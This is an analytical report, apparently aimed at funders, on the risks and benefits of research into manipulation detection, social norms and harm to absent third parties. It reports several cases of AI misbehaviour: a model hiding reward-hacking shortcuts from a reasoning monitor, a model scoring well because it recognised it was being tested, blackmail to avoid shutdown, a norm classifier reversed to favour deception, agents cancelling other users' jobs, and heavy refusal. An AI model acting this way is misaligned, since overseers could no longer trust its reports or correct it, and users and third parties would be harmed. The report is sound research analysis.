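Training an assistant until a classifier stops flagging it can teach it to conceal the behaviour the classifier looks for, though protective teams will be tempted to do this as well as filter. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training put pressure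 on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

Someone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The run was small and had nothing to do with manipulation, so a funder can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be for a sales assistant. But an assistant whose manipulation score falls during training might likewise have become more honest or just harder to catch, and the score doesn't show which. A funder can ask the team to keep a second detector, or preferably a panel of people, out of training and use it only to check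 the result.

### What to release

| Release | What an overseer gains | What a fraudster gains |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with yes-or-no labels | Can train and compare classifiers | Can train a scorer, though a prompted model may do as well |
| Technique and vulnerability labels | Can explain a warning to the user | Examples of which approach suits which weakness |
| Classifier weights | Can run it on a phone, so calls stay private | Unlimited practice that nobody sees |
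| Hosted access | Can use it without maintaining it | A limited number of tries on an account that the host can close |

Vulnerability labels are the easiest to withhold. Only about a fifth of the MentalManip dialogues have one, and a classifier can decide whether a call is manipulative without them. Models also predicted them poorly. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 9%, or 27% after seeing two examples. Wang and colleagues released the labels, along with a chart of which techniques tend to occur with which weaknesses. A team could instead publish only the yes-or-no labels and share the rest with researchers who apply.

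Simulated victims deserve more caution than labelled data. *CogManip* (2026) tests models in scenarios where a second model plays a user with assigned personality traits and psychological vulnerabilities, and the assistant gets a private instruction that sets its objective. This is a sensible way to measure how models behave under pressure, but the same setup could also be used to train a model to manipulate vulnerable people, much as simulated opponents have already been used to train persuasive models.

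Deciding whether to release the weights is harder. Running the classifier on users' phones protects their privacy best, but it is also the riskiest form of release, because anyone who installs the app gets the weights, including fraudsters. Gao and colleagues got a model with half a billion parameters, small enough that it could run on a phone, to 73.2% accuracy on MentalManip, slightly above GPT-5 Chat's 72.6%. Keeping the classifier on a server avoids releasing the weights, but users' calls then have to be sent there.

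Limits on hosted use give only partial protection. With r = 0.3, a fraudster who can score only twelve drafts gets half the gain he would get from scoring a thousand, and twelve requests look like ordinary use. Limits work better against someone who needs thousands of tries to find a script that evades the classifier. For the scam-call team, sharing the classifier only with a few banks still looks like the best compromise, and the banks could reduce false alarms by considering the score alongside the payment.

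### Has anyone misused them?

Wang and colleagues warn that somebody could use MentalManip to build scam chatbots, and Contro and colleagues worry about manipulative models that evade detection, but neither paper reports a case. MentalManip, MultiManip and ReaMent are all public, and the reuse researchers have documented is protective. For example, Gao and colleagues used MentalManip's phrases to find candidates and its dialogues to test their annotators.

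The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of safety. A gang that trained a scorer on MentalManip would not write a paper about it, and a victim would have no way of knowing. Gao and colleagues release ReaMent solely for research purposes, which only honest users will respect. The papers also don't report a bank or phone company using one of these classifiers to protect customers, and Contro and colleagues say theirs isn't ready. So far there is no documented gain, measured in months, for attackers or defenders. A funder who wants better evidence could pay for a register of who downloads the data and what they use it for, which would at least show whether any of them are defenders.

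## Research on social norms: does knowing a norm restrain a model?

Manipulation breaks one social norm among thousands. A norm is an expectation about behaviour that a group shares and enforces, even if only through mild disapproval. Research on norms could protect people more widely than a scam classifier, because a model that understood what people accept might avoid harms that nobody had thought to list. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new care home employee who has to learn unwritten norms, such as how residents queue for snacks and when she may change the television channel.

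Recognising a norm, predicting its enforcement and acting on it are different abilities. The employee recognises the norm if she can say that changing the channel without asking is rude. She predicts its enforcement if she knows who would object, whether they would notice and what excuse they would accept. She acts on it if she leaves the remote control alone. An employee who predicts enforcement very well but doesn't care about the residents will change the channel while the strict nurse is at lunch. So a funder needs to know which of these abilities a norm project would improve.

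### Tests of knowledge and enforcement

ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests whether models recognize norms. Models read short descriptions of situations and judge them, for example by deciding whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Scores correlate closely with general ability, so the next large model will probably do better anyway.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on first-person videos of moments when norms conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The model has to choose the best of five actions and the best reason for it. Across 1,853 questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 25.3% for always choosing the same option. Most errors came from mistakes in reasoning about norms,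 and under a quarter came from misreading the video. The models tested are now well behind the frontier.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing enforcement. In their simulation, a model plays a newcomer to a place such as a café, where scripted characters follow a hidden rule about, for example, which door to leave by. The rules are arbitrary, so the model can't recall them from training data. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to finish new errands without violating it. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%.

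The models learned mainly from their own penalties. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from characters in another group. Other characters made 173 moves that contradicted this belief, but the model revised it only when it received a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had learned from watching others, or from that and their own penalties.

Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate public penalty, so a model that respects the rule gets the same score as one that only avoids penalties. The two could behave very differently where a violation might go unpunished, such as in a care home at night.

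### Tests of conduct

MACHIAVELLI consists of 134 text adventure games in which annotators marked the choices that involve deception, killing, manipulation and other harms. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of them.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0% | 100 |
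| Trained only to score points | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful choices | 27.7% | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered by norm classifiers at half weight | 15.6% | 100 |
| Llama 2, a language model from 2023 | 12.8% | 104 |

Training for points alone produced many more violations. Penalising harm during that training removed most of the increase and lost few points. Steering an agent after training removed slightly more but lost nearly half of the points. Llama 2 hardly scored better than random play, so its low violation count is weak evidence of restraint and no evidence about current models.

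Frontier models follow norms much less often when nobody mentions the norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 550 simulated scenes where they can reach an ordinary goal either politely or rudely, for instance by using a crossing or by walking through traffic. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never followed it in the scenes about washing used dishes.

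Tests of privacy usually rest on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow in ways that fit the setting it came from. A carer may tell a pensioner's doctor that the pensioner forgets her tablets, but telling her insurer the same thing breaks a norm. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and calendars that contained details they shouldn't pass on. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents leaked personal preferences far more often (84.7%) than credit-card details (17.1%), which suggests that they recognise sensitive-looking data better than they judge who should receive it. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, so everyday rates are probably lower.

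An agent can also look discreet by refusing to act. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a comparison of fifteen agents that operate computers, GPT-5.4 leaked less partly because it refused to act in 41.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in only 1.7% and still ranked best on disclosure. The two agents best at completing tasks, both Gemini models, ranked lowest on disclosure.

### The argument that knowledge restrains

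Developers already train assistants to behave acceptably. If that training works, a model that breaks a norm has usually failed to notice it, and better knowledge will improve its conduct. The best evidence for this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave Gemini 3 Pro the same scenes and varied only the extra information it received.

| Extra information | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal |
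|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

A rule stated in a prompt is also an instruction, so the result in the last row could reflect either knowledge of the norm or obedience to the instruction. The scene description is better evidence because it contained no rule, and it helped almost as much. Gemini 3 Pro had apparently already learned the norm but failed to recognise that it applied. General norms from a database made little difference, so a funder should be sceptical of a project that mainly collects more of them.

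A model can judge an action wrong and still take it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had small open models judge what a character should do and then, in a separate call, act as that character. In one scenario, a hospital administrator will lose her job unless she falsifies waiting times. OLMo-3 judged that she should report the true figure, then entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five attempts, and less often without the pressure. The format may explain part of the gap between judgment and action, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act by giving a single letter.

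Three of the five instruction-trained models showed no detectable gap. Meta's training of the Llama 3.1 weights left a gap, while another organisation's training of the same weights did not. This is encouraging for funders of training methods, since the gap seems to depend on choices developers can change. Reasoning about the stakes first also reduced the gap in both models that had one. But it pushed models towards the written rule even when following it would harm someone who wasn't present, so a model that follows rules more reliably can still harm people when the rules don't protect them.

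The same gap between knowing a norm and following it appears in privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four small models. On synthetic examples, the classifiers could tell appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly. Yet Llama-3.1-8B leaked a secret in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the 200.

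### The argument that knowledge helps a system get away with more

Suppose a system cares only about its goal, and it gains 3 points by breaking a rule but loses 10 if somebody notices. If it knows only that people notice half of all violations, the expected loss is 5, so it always complies. Now suppose it learns to tell when the chance of detection is 90% and when it is 10%, and each is the case half the time. When the chance is 10%, the expected loss is only 1, so it breaks the rule every time. Better prediction of enforcement has raised its violations from none to half of all occasions, and people notice only a tenth of them.

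The effect can go the other way. If the gain is 6, the uninformed system breaks the rule every time, while the informed one breaks it only when it expects nobody to notice. Total violations fall by half, but the remaining ones are those least likely to be seen. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a fall in observed violations isn't enough.

Actual cases fit parts of this argument. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic uses as a test, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In reasoning that Anthropic published, one model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then chose it anyway. The model could recognise the norm and still find an excuse. Its threat also relied on a second norm, since an affair is useful for blackmail only if other people would condemn it.

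A model that recognises a test can predict that norms will be enforced. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it had realised they were tests. These results don't show what it would have done unobserved.

Norm knowledge can be turned against its purpose more directly. Mujtaba and colleagues steer an agent by mixing two sets of probabilities:

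chance of an action = (1 − α) × the game agent's probability + α × the norm classifier's probability

If the game agent would lie 90% of the time and a classifier set to avoid deception would lie 5% of the time, their mixture with α = 0.5 lies 47.5% of the time. Changing one sign makes the classifier favour deception, so it lies 95% of the time and the mixture lies 92.5% of the time. Mujtaba and colleagues changed the sign for agents already trained with the harm penalty. Violations involving deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of agents trained only for points.

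None of these studies trained a model to predict enforcement and then counted the violations it hid. The argument for restraint is therefore supported by better measurements, though most come from models already trained to behave well. Knowledge of norms helps a system that tends to comply, as this argument assumes, but it also helps one that tends to break norms and avoid detection, as the opposing argument assumes. Much therefore depends on whether training can change what a system tends to do.

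### Teaching Claude why

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested several ways of stopping older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the one about Kyle. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

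Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 near-copies of these tests in which an assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to 3%, and adding more such data lowered it to about 1%. Training on near-copies did not improve the results of Anthropic's separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misconduct, so it made the problem harder to detect without making the model much safer.

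The next experiment trained the model on quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The model never had to act in a dilemma itself. This dataset did as well on the tests as the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it did best on the audits for overall misbehaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered most. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, so ordinary advice about ethics did almost nothing. This is a reason to doubt that a large, cheap dataset of norms will improve a model's conduct.

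Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what its developer expects without fully adopting it.

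Other results from developers are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also working with Anthropic, found that training a model on documents about its intended values changed what it learned from later alignment training and reduced its misbehaviour in dilemmas. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse on narrower tests, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length.

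Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains survived further reinforcement learning, but they used training tasks aimed at harmlessness, which would be unlikely to undo them. OpenAI's reasoning training is a harder test of whether the effects of documents last. However, the two companies also used different documents and models, so it's unclear from this comparison why the results differ. Kutasov and colleagues write that it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

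It seems that teaching a model norms can change its conduct well beyond the training examples, but nobody can yet rely on this. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that the tests would miss.

### Whose norms?

A daughter asks the AI assistant at her mother's doctor's surgery for her mother's test results. In some families everyone would expect it to tell her, and in others the mother would feel betrayed. A model trained on one community's answer will offend or harm people in communities that expect the other.

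Models probably lean towards Western, English-speaking norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes their moral judgements as narrow in this way and more rigid than people's. Privacy norms also vary between organisations and legal systems, according to *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents.

Benchmarks tend to hide this variation because researchers settle disagreements before scoring. Guo and colleagues kept a private detail only if a language model, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, objected to its disclosure in all three roles. Rezaei and colleagues made the final decision when their two validators disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with a consensus, but gives little idea of what it would do for the daughter.

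Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) kept more of the disagreement among annotators in *PrivacyAlign*. They asked 599 people to compare agents' messages and explain their choices, then used the explanations to reward small models during training. The trained models matched people's privacy judgements better. But pairs of annotators agreed on whether a message leaked private information only 78% of the time, so the models partly learned the majority's preferences.

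Learning norms on the spot would avoid relying on a fixed consensus, but it makes a model depend on how those around it behave. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. A funder could reasonably ask for local learning on matters such as queues and televisions, and a fixed minimum standard for matters such as medical records.

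### Censorship and surveillance

A model that judges actions against norms can restrain its own behaviour, but it can also police other people's. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, NormPredictor, to identify which norm applies in a first-person image, and it was right in 67.3% of scenes. They built it to guide a robot, but somebody could connect a similar model to street cameras. Likewise, a system that recognises disrespect in messages could serve a government that counts criticism as disrespect.

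Poor accuracy offers only limited protection here. A pensioner who gets ten false scam warnings for every correct one stops reading them. A censor with the same error rate can delete all eleven messages, because the mistakes harm the people who wrote them rather than the censor. These risks follow from how the systems work, but the studies here don't document any such use.

Research on teaching models to judge others may also help them restrain themselves, so funders can't simply avoid it. Li and colleagues trained a small model on different tasks and tested it on unfamiliar rules. It succeeded in 7 of 51 episodes after learning both to choose permitted actions and to judge other characters' actions, compared with 1 after learning only to choose and none after learning only to judge. These numbers are too small to prove much. A cautious grant could pay for both kinds of training but release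 only the part that checks an agent's own plans.

### What a norm project should measure

A high score on recognising norms isn't enough to show that a project improves safety. The team should measure what the model does when nobody mentions the rule and again when the rule is stated, since the difference shows how much of the problem comes from failing to notice the rule. It should report task success and refusals alongside violations, so that an agent can't score well by doing nothing.

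The test also has to vary whether the model has reason to think anyone will notice. Suppose two projects start from a model that breaks a norm 20% of the time, and that people check 10% of its actions in real use.

| | Violations when watched | Violations when unwatched | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Project A | 10% | 12% | 11.8% |
| Project B | 2% | 28% | 25.4% |

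An ordinary benchmark would favour project B, which makes things worse. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 trials per condition, which is feasible in a simulated test. The unwatched condition is hard to build because a model that picks up signs of a test may behave as if it is watched in every condition. Hidden checks on ordinary use, with users' consent, would be a useful supplement.

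The team should also hold out a test that looks nothing like its training data, because Kutasov and colleagues' near-copies did well on everything except the audits. For norms that communities dispute, it should report results for each community separately. Before releasing a norm classifier, the team should try reversing it, as Mujtaba and colleagues did. If changing a sign makes an agent seek out violations, the team should count that use in its estimate of harmful months.

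## Research on harm to people outside the conversation

An assistant that knows every norm about landlords and tenants can still write an unfair letter, because it hears only one side. Suppose a landlord says that his tenant has paid late three times and is impossible to deal with, and asks for a letter telling her to leave by the end of the month. He doesn't mention that the boiler broke in November, or that she has written to him about it twice. The tenant, a third party to the conversation, may lose her home because of the letter and has no chance to correct his account. *TrustMI* (2026), which concerns how far assistants trust their users, treats such requests as a separate category, and one of its examples is a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour.

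### Why the tenant drops out

Developers have built assistants around a single user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of 58 studies by Chen, Lu and colleagues, explains that the standard chat format has only one "user" role. Training also usually reduces people's feedback to one score. When a landlord asks an assistant about a tenant, the tenant therefore enters the conversation only through the landlord's description.

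Training then works against the tenant. People compare two draft letters, a reward model learns which kind they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards that kind. A letter that takes the landlord's side will often win because the person comparing the drafts has read only his message, and the tenant never rates either draft. Ryu, Kim and colleagues, in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, likewise describe flattery by AI as a by-product of training on users' preferences.

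The bias in the training data is measurable but small. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to requests for advice from three datasets that developers use for this training. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. Training may amplify a small difference that recurs across many comparisons, but these figures don't show how much of the flattery in finished models comes from this bias.

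### Telling both sides that they are right

Social sycophancy means affirming users' actions and self-image, as distinct from agreeing with their factual claims. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested for it by presenting a dispute from each side:

1. They took a post from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer was not at fault.
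2. GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view.
3. Each model read the two versions separately and had to answer, in a single label, whether the narrator was at fault.
4. If the model cleared both narrators, the pair counted as sycophantic.

On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the 1,591 pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15% of pairs, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better, so scaling alone may not fix the problem.

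The forced choice probably inflates these figures a little. A model that would judge nobody at fault has to clear both narrators, and the rewritten story may leave out damaging facts, as a real wrongdoer would. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 scenarios and found that verdicts of no fault changed more often than any others when the researchers altered how the story was told. The models in *ELEPHANT* are also old now. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering.

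A funder should also check which product a team has tested. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer apps with the interfaces that programmers use, and the landlord is probably using an app. His mood may also matter. According to *SyPS* (2026), a model with a moderate average score can still change its judgement when the user sounds distressed or assertive.

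Flattery from a model seems to affect how people treat someone who isn't in the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Compared with people who got a franker model, those who got a flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The flattering model also mentioned the other person less often. The experiments measured intentions, so it remains unclear how many apologies the flattery prevented.

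The participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A company that makes its assistant fairer to the tenant may therefore lose the landlord as a customer. That strengthens the case for a grant, because companies are unlikely to do this work without one, but it also makes it less certain that any of them would adopt the result.

### When models do notice the other person

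Models often recognise harm to other people better than harm to the user. In *Safety for Whom*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant that sees through the user's smart glasses, and sorted them by who would be hurt. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the harm in 84.4% of the requests that would hurt somebody in view, but in only 46.8% of those that would hurt the user. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 recognised it in 92.4% and 65.0%.

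This seems to contradict the Reddit results, but the requests differ. Someone who asks where to hide a camera reveals the harm in the question. The landlord's request looks like ordinary paperwork and is unfair only because of what he left out. Neglect is probably worst in cases like his, which *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* also targets.

To score understanding, Han, Jeon and colleagues asked each model what the user wanted to do, who could be harmed, how, and with what consequence. An assistant could answer the same questions before it acts, as a simple form of stakeholder listing. For the landlord's letter, it would list the tenant and anybody who lives with her, identify the harm as a forced move, and might then ask whether she has given a reason for paying late.

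Listing the people affected isn't enough, though. Han, Jeon and colleagues pooled results from nine models and found that the models refused 50.2% of the requests they recognised as harmful and 24.4% of the rest, so they helped with about half of the requests in the first group. The researchers asked about harm separately from the request itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that listed the people affected first would have answered differently.

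### Putting other people into the reward

A more direct approach is to make the absent person's welfare part of what the system is trained to maximise. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for reinforcement learning agents. While the agent works, it earns its own reward, multiplied by α₁. When it finishes, it also gets a bonus or penalty for the situation it leaves behind:

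final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the final situation. V(s′) is one estimate of the total future reward that somebody else can expect from there, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate is correct. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The two α's are "caring coefficients", and α₂ sets how much other people matter to the agent.

Suppose the landlord's assistant chooses between a harsh letter, worth 10 to him, and a moderate one that gives the dates of the late payments and proposes a repayment plan, worth 8. The harsh letter costs the tenant 2 if she can move in with her sister and 30 if she has nowhere to go. If the chance of the sister having room is 70%, the expected cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4. The moderate letter costs her 1 either way. With α₁ and γ both set to 1, the totals are:

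| α₂ | Harsh letter | Moderate letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 8.96 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

The assistant switches to the moderate letter once α₂ passes 2/9.4, or about 0.21. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that counts only the worst possible case. The harsh letter then counts as a loss of 30 for the tenant, and the assistant switches at about 0.07. In a third version, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

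In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a small grid world with a single key to the workshop. An agent with α₂ = 0 left with the key, scoring −24 while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, so the agent returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, it let the other agent go first, which moved eight points from itself to the other agent.

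Real tenants are much harder to model than an agent that follows a fixed script. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic estimates of other people's futures, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. In the landlord's case, the result depends mostly on the figure of 30, which his assistant has no way to know.

Side-effect penalties need less information about other people. Instead of estimating anybody's welfare, the designer charges the agent for changing the world:

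new reward = own reward − β × distance from a baseline

The baseline may be the starting situation or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the size of the penalty. One way to measure the distance, summarised by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, is to count the situations the agent can no longer reach. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead measures how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

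Both measures concern the agent's own options. If the landlord's agent changes the lock on the flat and keeps the new key, it can still go everywhere it could before, so the penalty may be close to zero even though the tenant is locked out. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* itself warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an older method in which the agent imagines itself in the other party's position. That method would detect the harm to the tenant, but it works only to the extent that the two want the same things.

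### Agents that act for their users

The landlord may eventually let an AI agent send the letter, book the locksmith and advertise the flat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared how human and AI agents respond to instructions to cheat. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people, but the language models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human letting agent might refuse to invent a complaint from the neighbours, and a landlord who replaces her with software loses that check.

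Honest agents can also produce bad results when each one serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The comparison used 77 scenarios in which people compete for something scarce. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | What people share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
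|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | A budget for AI use | 64% | 30% |
| Software team | Time to merge code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best achievable. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the clinic abandoning the routine patient who lost the slot. In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did.

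Agents serving one person weren't always ruthless toward others. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient in the clinic, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the research group, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a project that reports only the group's total can hide the harm to people whose work an agent cancelled.

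Much of the damage had more to do with procedure than with understanding other people. In the food and travel setting, agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% without it. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

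Results of this kind should appeal to a funder, because a fraudster gains nothing from a program that makes agents read their messages. But the results may not apply to the landlord and the tenant. All the scenarios left room for a useful compromise, and two people in a dispute over a home would both have to trust the same agent before it could serve them.

### Whether manipulators gain little

The usual argument that this research favours safety is that it would help overseers but not people who misuse models. A fraudster targeting a pensioner, for example, needs to know what she believes but doesn't care what happens to her neighbours, so a model that is better at noticing harm to them would not help him.

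Some threats exploit a person's concern for someone else. For example, a caller tells a pensioner that her grandson has crashed a car and needs bail money within the hour. To make the call work, he has to pick the relative she worries about most, preferably one she can't reach in the next ten minutes. A system that infers who matters to whom, from messages or a few minutes of conversation, would give him both. The blackmail in Anthropic's test scenario also involves people outside the conversation.

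Schemes that shift costs onto people who can't object are less dramatic and probably more common. Suppose a company with 200 tenants adds an unjustified fee of £15 a month. It collects £36,000 a year, and each tenant loses £180, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a model predicts which 20 tenants would fight the fee, the company can exempt them and still collect £32,400 with hardly any complaints. This would take the same information as a stakeholder list, plus a prediction of who is likely to object.

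*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability for the harm an agent does to people outside the conversation depends on a record that traces the harm back to somebody. The people harmed also need to find out about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those people rarely got notice of the action or any way to challenge it.

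The reward in *Be Considerate* is dual-use because, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, someone could set the coefficient to harm others. With α₂ = −0.5, the harsh letter scores 10 + 5.2 = 15.2 and the moderate one 8.5, so the assistant prefers the harsh letter, which hurts the tenant more. A spiteful landlord could hurt her without the formula, but its estimates might help him by showing what she could least bear to lose.

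The claim therefore holds for only part of the field. Tests that present both sides of a dispute, and training that makes a model act on harm it already recognises, change a model's tendencies but give a fraudster almost no help. Notices to the people affected and records of who ordered an action are safer still, because they protect the tenant without requiring anyone to model her mind. Research on predicting whom a person loves, or who will put up with a loss, helps fraudsters much more. A funder should include months of harmful use when assessing it, even if the applicants want to protect absent people.

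Models also seem to get better at recognizing harm as they become more capable, just as they learn more about norms. In *Safety for Whom*, the two closed commercial models understood far more of the harmful requests than the small open ones did, so a grant for research on recognition alone would probably change little.

### Whose interests count

Much of what an assistant does for one person leaves someone else worse off. If it helps a man sell his flat, the losing bidder is worse off, but few people would say that he has wronged her. A reward that adds up everyone's gains and losses can't distinguish losses that wrong someone from losses that don't, so somebody has to decide in advance which losses count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would let an agent consider climate and waterways as well as people, which adds more interests to weigh and makes the weights more arbitrary.

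An agent that cares more about one outsider can also harm another. In one example, an agent heading for an exit can take a short cut through somebody's garden. If it gives the gardener's interests a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it builds a fence, at a penalty of 50 to itself, and a third agent then has to take the long way too. Similarly, a landlord's assistant could harm a tenant's neighbours by becoming so protective of her that it wouldn't help the landlord deal with noise at three in the morning.

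Anthropic's constitution, parts of which appear in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), relies on rules of thumb instead of weights. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It generally treats harm Claude causes directly as worse than harm someone else freely does with Claude's help, and holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. By these rules, the assistant could help the landlord with a lawful letter, but an agent that changed the tenant's lock on its own initiative would be much harder to excuse.

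The paternalism objection is that users are entitled to an assistant on their side. The landlord may be telling the whole truth but be unable to prove it in a chat window. Being fair to the absent party can even be dangerous. A woman who asks for help writing to a violent partner she is leaving may not mention the violence, and an assistant that urges her to consider his feelings could put her at risk.

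Crude corrections for sycophancy make assistants worse advisers. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate, it accepted the framing of people seeking everyday advice in about 2% of cases, compared with 60% for human advisers. They found that asking for two opposite perspectives worked better, but note that users may not want this on sensitive subjects.

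A project should therefore count how many users its assistant questions without cause, since false alarms add up here as they do with scam warnings. If 5% of requests for such letters are unfair to the recipient, and an assistant objects to 80% of those and 10% of the fair ones, about seven in ten objections will be to fair requests. That would be intolerable if each objection were a refusal. If each is a single question, such as whether the tenant has said why she paid late, an honest landlord loses a few seconds and still gets his letter.

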